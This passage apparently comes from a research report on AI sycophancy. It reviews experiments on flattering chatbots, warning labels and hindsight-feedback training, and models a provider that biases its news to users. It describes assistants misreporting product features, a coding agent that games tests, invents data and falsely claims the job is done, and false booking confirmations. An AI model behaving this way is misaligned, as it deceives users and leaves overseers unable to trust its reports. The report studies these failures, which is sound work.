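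Approval therefore seems to rise with agreement up to about the amount that ordinary assistants already provide, and then level off. Naveed and Fain didn't separate agreement from warmth, so a more tactful version of the accurate assistant might have done better. The more sycophantic versions also didn't influence people's opinions more. Participants changed their ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between the four assistants. Only the accurate assistant seemed to make participants less sure of their opinions. Their confidence fell in 14% of discussions with it, compared with 4% of those with the ordinary model.

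### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how much useful information the chatbot had to offer. The simulated chatbot passes on one piece of evidence per round, and the confirming chatbot in the number puzzle showed only sequences that fitted the user's guess. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot mixed supporting and opposing arguments. In the quarrels Cheng and colleagues studied, the assistant had only the user's account of what happened, so it could add little except a verdict. Cheng and colleagues also compared approval with criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with no chatbot.

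The founder falls in between. Her assistant can tell her things she doesn't know, which should help. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had already read a full description of the problem, usually with the odds and payments, and could check the chatbot's arguments against it. The founder has no such description of the market for dog-walking apps, and may depend on the assistant for the facts it exaggerates.

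Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions, so their main measure would have missed a chatbot making everyone's forecasts more optimistic by the same amount. The two groups' answers moved by almost equal amounts in opposite directions, so there was little overall drift. That doesn't rule out a shift toward optimism, because in most of the tasks a higher answer, such as giving more money to a stranger, wasn't a more optimistic one. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary assistants don't drive people to extremes, but it provides very little evidence about whether people discount overly optimistic answers.

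### Noticing the bias and still believing the answer

The model's users correct exactly for what they know about a source. Several experiments suggest that real people notice bias but don't correct for it much. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants judged the chatbots more sycophantic than the human advisers, but also more rational, more trustworthy and more convincing. Donations were about the same in all three groups, so the greater trust didn't give the chatbots more influence.

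Knowing how reliable a source is may not help much either. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026; DGP stands for "data-generating process"), participants stated a belief, received an AI's recommendation of "over 21" or "under 21", and then revised their belief. The researchers told one group how accurate the recommendations were. That group later estimated the AI's accuracy better than the group that wasn't told, but both groups had moved their beliefs towards its recommendations in much the same way. In the news model, by contrast, those accuracy rates determine how far a person's belief moves.

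Warning labels, which American lawmakers are considering, are a more practical test. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people talked to a version of GPT-4o about a real quarrel. The chatbot treated whatever they had done as justified. Some people saw no label, and others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first said only that the chatbot was AI. The second added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

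The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The table shows the effects of the other two labels, in standard deviations compared with no label.

| Measure | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Willingness to return | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Conviction of being right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
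| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, conviction fell nearly as much as perceived objectivity, though only the fall in perceived objectivity is statistically significant. The contrast is therefore less sharp than their conclusion that labels change how people see the chatbot but not how it influences them. The researchers decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be worthwhile. Their results don't rule out that either warning reduces conviction by that much, but they do rule out that the longer warning increases willingness to repair the relationship by that much.

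Any benefit must still be small compared with the harm. If people's answers about being right varied by about 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, even the largest reduction consistent with the data would be about 0.3 points. In Cheng and colleagues' similar experiment, people who talked to an endorsing chatbot scored about one point higher than those who talked to a critical one.

The warnings lowered participants' trust, so unlike the model's users, they did not already know everything about the chatbot's habits. But their conviction did not clearly fall, as it should have if they had taken the chatbot's answers at face value and could correct for bias once warned. They seem to have learned something about the chatbot and failed to apply it to themselves. The wording may be partly to blame, because "may agree" gives no idea how often. The warnings also did not make people feel any less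 understood, and in the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, feeling understood was associated with a stronger preference for the assistant over friends and family as a source of advice.

The labels also made people less willing to come back. A provider that tuned its assistant on return visits would therefore have a reason to omit them, even if they improved users' judgement.

### How users catch an assistant flattering them

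Some users detect the bias themselves. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, from the second half of 2025. Users noticed stock compliments and contradictions between answers. They also asked other assistants the same question, or asked ChatGPT about things they already knew.

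One of them, who was relying on ChatGPT for a start-up, tested it by proposing plainly bad ideas, and it supported every one. In the model's terms, the user was estimating how often the source reports bad conditions as good, which a person needs to know to discount its reports. If an assistant praises every bad idea, its praise carries no information and the right response is to ignore it.

The method works only with ideas the user already knows to be bad, and an assistant that recognizes an absurd proposal as bad may still overrate a mediocre one. It also doesn't protect users from a false story. If the assistant correctly says that 75% of launchers came first, a second assistant or a search engine may well confirm the figure, since all of them draw on the same record. The mistake is treating that figure as the founder's own chance in a strong market.

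Many users then wrote standing instructions that told ChatGPT to challenge them, or learned to ask neutral questions that didn't hint at the answer they wanted. Others skipped the compliments or switched to a rival. Compliments are the easiest part of the bias to see, and skipping them leaves any bias in the choice of facts. One user, who had believed in a project because ChatGPT praised it, lost all motivation and gave it up after learning that the praise was unreliable. This was an overcorrection, because unreliable praise is not evidence that a project is bad.

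Not everyone wanted less sycophancy. By a rough keyword count, about 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or similar behaviour and about 9% was negative. Some people valued the support when they were lonely or in a crisis. People posting on the forum had chosen to write about ChatGPT, so they probably notice its habits more than most users do.

A small change to the experiment proposed in the previous section would measure discounting directly. The researchers could withhold the assistant's rate of exaggeration from half of the participants, then look at those in that half who get the true story with rosy news. By this reference's calculation, people who somehow allowed for the exaggeration in full would expect to earn 25 cents on average, and people who took the news at face value would expect 75 cents. Both would expect 50 cents if the reports were honest, so an average above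 50 cents would mean that rosy news can raise expectations without a false story.

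## What changes when feedback comes after the outcome?

In Eliaz and Spiegler's model, every founder learns how her launch went but keeps believing the false story. This is because she sees only one result of her own, which can't contradict the story, and because the figures that seem to support it are real.

In the worked example, founders who hear good news expect to earn 0.207 but earn 0.104 on average. Each founder either gets a paying win, which leaves her 0.75 ahead, or loses the 0.25 that launching cost her. A founder who loses can blame bad luck, since she thought a paying win was less likely than not. By this reference's calculation, someone would have to follow about 90 launches before the shortfall in earnings was twice as large as chance alone typically produces.

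Later founders interpret the record using the same story. Splitting the launches by demand would expose the mistake, but a founder who thinks demand has no bearing on who comes first has no reason to split them. Eliaz and Spiegler accept that systematic observation of the past could refute such illusions, but assume that people don't check.

A provider could record outcomes that its users don't. If it asked 400 of these founders what they had earned, their average earnings would fall short of what they had expected by more than four times the usual sampling error. Whether this changes the assistant depends on how much the provider cares about the answers.

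### How much weight on real payoffs is enough?

Suppose a provider maximises a weighted average of the payoff users expect, with weight 1 − w, and the payoff they receive, with weight w. In the news model, w is zero. The weight w could also represent the share of ratings that users give after the outcome, if those ratings reflect the payoff they received and earlier ratings reflect the payoff they expected.

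The calculations under this heading are this reference's own. If the provider tells the empowering story and reports a share q₀ of weak markets as strong, the mixture comes to

½ [ f₁ − c(1 + q₀) + (1 − w)(f₀ − f₁) × q₀/(1 + q₀) ]

Founders both expect and pay the cost of wasted launches, so that cost counts in full. The extra hope counts only with weight 1 − w because it never turns into a payoff. The best level of bias for the provider is then

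q₀ = max{ 0, min{ 1, √((1 − w)(f₀ − f₁)/c) − 1 } }

This has the same form as the earlier formula for an audience where some users know the true causes. With f₀ = 1, f₁ = 0.5 and c = 0.25, it gives the following results.

| Weight on real payoffs (w) | Weak markets reported as strong | Payoff expected | Payoff received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 0.146 | 0.073 |
| 0.1 | 34% | 0.146 | 0.082 |
| 0.25 | 22% | 0.143 | 0.097 |
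| 0.4 | 10% | 0.135 | 0.113 |
| 0.5 or more | 0% | 0.125 | 0.125 |

A weight of 0.25 removes nearly half of the harm to founders, and a weight of 0.5 removes all of it. The weight needed to make the news fully accurate is 1 − c/(f₀ − f₁), so it is higher when acting costs less. With the founder's original figures, where launching costs a tenth of the prize, the weight is 0.75.

Eliaz and Spiegler say they believe a weighted average of material and anticipatory utility "would deliver similar qualitative results". In this example, that is true when the weight on material payoffs is small, but at a weight of 0.5 the optimistic bias disappears. Their remark is about users who weigh both kinds of payoff when they choose a source. A user who believes the false story can't weigh them against each other in advance, because she thinks the payoff she expects is the one she will get. The real payoff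 can influence her choice only after she receives it.

It takes more outcome feedback to make the provider honest if users believe what they are told, as the evidence on discounting suggests many do. A founder who takes good news at face value and believes the empowering story becomes more hopeful with every false report, and the provider's gain doesn't shrink. The provider then does best to report strong demand every time until w reaches 1 − c/f₀, which is 0.75 here, and to be honest above that, so a modest amount of outcome feedback wouldn't change what it reports.

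Outcome feedback also corrects inaccurate news better than it corrects a false story. Once the news is accurate, founders in this example make the same decisions and earn the same amounts under either story, so their payoffs give the provider no reason to stop telling the false one. In the earlier example with three levels of demand, the false story raises users' hopes even when the news is accurate. A provider would prefer that story at any weight below 1, because the extra hope does users no harm that would show up in their outcomes.

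### Training on simulated outcomes

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared assistants trained on ratings given before and after the outcome. Their theory starts from almost the same quantity as the news model. A user's "foresight value" is the payoff she expects from her later decisions, given what she believes at the end of the conversation:

foresight value = Σ b(s) × EU(s)

The user gives each state of the world s a probability b(s), and EU(s) is the average payoff her behaviour would earn in that state. Her anticipatory utility is the sum of these payoffs, each weighted by b(s). Liang and colleagues argue that if an assistant's reward depends on this value, training will favour answers that make b too optimistic. They propose replacing b(s) with probabilities from a separate model of the world that the conversation can't influence, which gives the "hindsight value".

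In this setup, the user can be wrong about which state she is in but not about how states and actions lead to payoffs. The experiments therefore test optimistic news but not false stories, which matter most for users who trust what they read.

Liang and colleagues built three settings in which a chatbot advises a user on buying a product, choosing a restaurant or picking an online course. Each setting has three options, each option has a price and eight features, and some features are unspecified. The chatbot can see the full list but the user can't. The user has a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television, and may choose one option or none. Choosing nothing scores 0, and choosing an option that fails the requirement scores −1. Choosing an option that meets it scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a user who pays $1,500 when a suitable option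 was available for $1,200 scores 0.8.

A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the users. It talked to the chatbot, made a decision and gave a preference between two conversations. In one version of the training it gave this preference straight away, while in the other it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television met the requirement. The team collected 11,000 comparisons for each version and used them to train two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

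With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily during training while the users' true score fell. The table shows Llama-2-7B's final results in the shopping setting, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

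An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated shoppers bought something that lacked the one feature they needed, and would have done better to buy nothing. In one conversation, the model trained on immediate ratings told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while the model trained in hindsight said that none of the three had it. Satisfaction also rose while scores fell in the restaurant and course settings.

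The gap also depended on the training method. The scores above come from a method in which the model keeps writing new answers and a reward model scores them. When Llama-2-7B instead learned directly from a fixed set of compared answers, immediate feedback lowered its true score to −0.51. Immediate feedback therefore did more harm when the model was rewarded for new answers that pleased users than when it learned from answers users had already preferred.

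*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on human feedback can make assistants more prone to making statements without regard for the truth. The experiment used 3,600 shopping scenarios in which a feature was present, absent or unknown, and a language model judged whether the assistant described the feature as present, absent or uncertain. The unknown case is most like the founder's, because nobody can look up next year's demand for a dog-walking app.

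### How people rated the same advice twice

Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people. Half used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate feedback, and the other half used a version trained on hindsight feedback. The researchers told each person which feature they needed in a product. Participants asked the chatbot about that feature and the price, decided whether to buy the product, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

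| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before the outcome, people rated the two assistants almost equally, and the difference of 0.05 could easily be due to chance. A company that compared them by first ratings would have seen no reason to prefer either, though one left its users far worse off. People who gave higher first ratings also tended to get better results if they used the assistant trained in hindsight, but not if they used the other one.

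This is strong evidence that a rating given after the outcome can pick up harm that an earlier rating misses. It is weaker evidence about current assistants, because the trained models were small and are now old, language models supplied all of the training feedback, and participants were shopping for products that met someone else's requirements. Model size affects how often a modern assistant would learn to lie about a television, but the lesson about timing doesn't depend on it.

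The founder's question is also harder to simulate. A simulator can check a product list to see whether a television has 8K resolution, but it has to predict who will come first in a crowded market. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulator are fairly harmless, because the assistant's answers can't influence the simulator's predictions and so the assistant gains nothing by trying to distort them. That holds if the simulator stays fixed. Suppose it has learned the empowering story and gives everyone who launches the same chance of coming first. It will still penalise false good news, because launches in weak markets cost money and earn nothing, but it won't penalise the false story.

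However, simulated hindsight can correct a false story only if the simulator is based on the true one, so the problem returns if the provider keeps refitting the simulator to the latest record. More false good news leads to more launches in weak markets, where success is easy, and the simulator then raises its estimate of everybody's chances. By this reference's calculation, the simulated payoff then equals the inflated payoff that founders expect in the news model, and training would again favour reporting 41% of weak markets as strong.

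Liang and colleagues also prove that feedback approaches the ideal as the evaluator sees further ahead. If people discount each later step by a factor γ, an evaluator who sees N steps misses at most a share γ^(N+1) of the largest difference that outcomes could make. In this reference's own example, with weekly steps and a γ of 0.99, an evaluator who sees a month of outcomes could still miss about 95% of that difference, and one who sees two years could miss about 35%. One step is enough for a television, but an evaluator can learn little about a founder's second year from her first month.

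### Do people still like agreement once they know the truth?

Learning the outcome might not change ratings much if people rate answers highly just because they enjoy being agreed with. *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy* (Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran, 2026) describes an experiment, registered in May 2026, that could separate this pleasure from mistaken trust. The plan was for 800 American adults to answer multiple-choice questions, see an AI's answers to 30 of them and rate each AI answer from zero to five stars. Half would learn the correct answer before rating and half afterwards. To make the ratings matter to participants, the researchers would tell them that their ratings will be used to find the kind of assistant they want.

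The questions cover either English and mathematics or misperceptions about social and political groups. The researchers also vary how often the AI agrees with people who are wrong (25% of the time in one version, 45% in the other) while keeping its accuracy nearly the same. The most useful comparison is between two wrong answers, one that matches the participant's own and one that doesn't. Someone who doesn't yet know the truth will probably prefer the matching answer because she thinks it is right. If she still prefers it after learning that both are wrong, she must value the agreement itself.

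A provider that collected ratings after the truth came out would fix the first problem but not the second. Caprini and colleagues do not appear to have published results yet. They report that the smallest effect in a pilot was 0.62 standard deviations, which is large, but they don't give its direction. The study also won't measure hope, because participants' futures don't depend on the answers to its questions.

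### Ratings from people who acted on the advice

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked through real users' conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for ones that could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They count coming to believe something false as "disempowerment", so an empowering narrative would qualify if it were false.

A language model classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. About 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Most often, this arose because Claude validated what the user already thought. The next most common cause was false precision, meaning exact answers to questions that nobody could answer exactly. Common subjects included claims about future outcomes. Giving the founder a confident 64.6% chance of success would be a small example of false precision if the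 figure came from launches in other conditions.

To see how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings for such conversations with the average for all rated conversations.

| | Potential for distortion | Signs that the distortion had happened |
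|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

The typical distorted action was a message that Claude drafted and the user sent to a partner, former partner or relative. Some users came back to say that they instantly regretted sending it or that it hadn't sounded like them. People who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept believing them, even after acting on them, and kept rating the conversations well.

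This appears to fit the news model's prediction. A user who sends a bad message gets a bad reply within hours and knows which message caused it. But a user can keep a false belief about how the world works despite its consequences, because they interpret those consequences through the belief. In one group of cases, users lost money, damaged relationships or became isolated, and most still expressed no regret.

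But much of this contrast comes from how the researchers identified the cases. They found distorted actions partly by looking for regret, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. They found distorted beliefs partly from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from satisfied users. The ratings also cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. The study therefore can't show how much an outcome changes a user's opinion, but it does show that the provider sometimes learns of a user's regret when the consequence is quick and the user returns to the same conversation.

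The effect of users' approval on an assistant also depends on the provider's other training. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 messages designed to tempt an assistant into disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times and used the reward model to choose among the answers. Choosing from more answers barely changed the share of disempowering ones, so the reward model did little to encourage or prevent the disempowering answers that users seemed to like.

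Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similar pattern in three public collections of people's choices between two answers. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was justified. So whether feedback given before the outcome teaches flattery depends on the subject, whether the user is right, and the instructions raters follow.

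### How soon the outcome appears

Outcome feedback can restrain an assistant only if the outcome arrives, the user or provider can connect it to the answer, and it influences training. The table gives this report's own judgements of how well four kinds of advice meet these conditions.

| Advice | When the outcome appears | Can anyone trace it to the answer? | Does it reach training? |
|---|---|---|---|
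| Coding | Seconds to days | Usually, by running the code | Often, because tests can score answers automatically |
| Shopping | Days | Yes for listed features, less so for durability | Sometimes, if the assistant's maker sees returns |
| Health | Days to years | Partly, because many problems clear up anyway | Rarely |
| Careers and business | Months to years | Hardly, because people try once and much else changes | Almost never |

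Outcomes are easiest to check in coding. A developer who is told that a program works can run it to check, and a provider can run it thousands of times without asking any user. An assistant that gave false hope about code would soon lose its reward and its customers. Coding was also the subject of about 40% of the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, and potential disempowerment was close to zero in those conversations.

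Liang and colleagues tested feedback after the outcome on shopping, where it works well for features that a buyer can check. It works less well for a claim that a washing machine will last fifteen years. A retailer with its own assistant can match the assistant's advice to returned goods, but the developer of a general assistant may never learn what the customer bought.

With health advice, users often learn the outcome but have trouble telling whether the advice caused it. In the earlier example of the injured knee, half of the people who exercised and recovered would have recovered anyway, yet all of them may credit the advice. A patient who was told that exercise makes no difference, and who recovered without it, would also think the assistant had been right. Thumbs-up from recovered patients would reward both answers, though the second is false.

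Feedback after the outcome helps least with the founder's question. She launches only once, and her result comes a year or two later and depends on rivals, money, timing and her own work as well as on the answer. By then the provider will probably have replaced the model, perhaps several times. She may also have stopped using the assistant, especially if her company failed, so a provider that surveys only active users will hear mostly from founders who succeeded.

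The two false stories also differ in how easily outcomes can expose them. If the assistant tells a founder that success is up to her and she launches, she sees the result. But if it tells her that launching would make no difference and she keeps her job, she never learns what would have happened. The shopping experiment had the same limitation, since participants who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating. Outcome feedback could therefore make an assistant less likely to raise false hopes without making it less likely to discourage people falsely. It might even teach an assistant to discourage people, because results are less likely to contradict that advice.

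In Anthropic's summary of the disempowerment study, signs that a distortion had actually happened appeared in about 0.57% of conversations about relationships and in fewer than about 0.1% of those about careers or business. The lower potential for distortion in business conversations (about 1.2%, against 9.5% for relationships) could explain this difference by itself, so the difference doesn't show that bad career advice goes unnoticed because its results come late.

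### Outcome feedback covers only what someone checks

False reports can go uncorrected even when outcomes are quick and traceable. A coding agent rewarded for passing a set of tests can sometimes pass them with code that works only for those cases. It might also fail to connect to a payment service, substitute invented data and say the job is finished. If the tests don't cover payments and the reward doesn't depend on an accurate account of the work, training won't correct this. The simulated booking assistant described earlier likewise gave false confirmations without being penalized.

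This suggests that an assistant could become very reliable at coding while remaining too optimistic about businesses. Some honesty may carry over between subjects. After training only on shopping, Liang and colleagues' hindsight model did better on general tests of truthfulness. Its average accuracy on one set of tests for invented facts rose from 44% to 50%, and its score on a sycophancy test from the same collection improved slightly, from 0.685 to 0.667 (lower is better). None of these tests included questions about what causes success.

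Checking the wrong outcome can make matters worse. Suppose a provider followed up with every founder and rewarded the assistant whenever one of them came first. The reward would depend on a real result and ignore how anyone felt about the answer. The table shows this reference's calculation of what that rule would reward among the 2,000 founders in the worked example.

| Weak markets reported as strong | Founders who come first | Average payoff received |
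|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 0.125 |
| 41% | 914 | 0.073 |
| 100% | 1,500 | 0.000 |

The provider would train its assistant to report strong demand every time, exaggerating more than it would if it cared only about giving founders hope. Founders can most easily come first in markets where coming first earns them nothing, so the number of winners rises as founders' earnings fall. To reward honest reports, the provider would have to measure what founders earned after costs, including founders who had stopped using the assistant.
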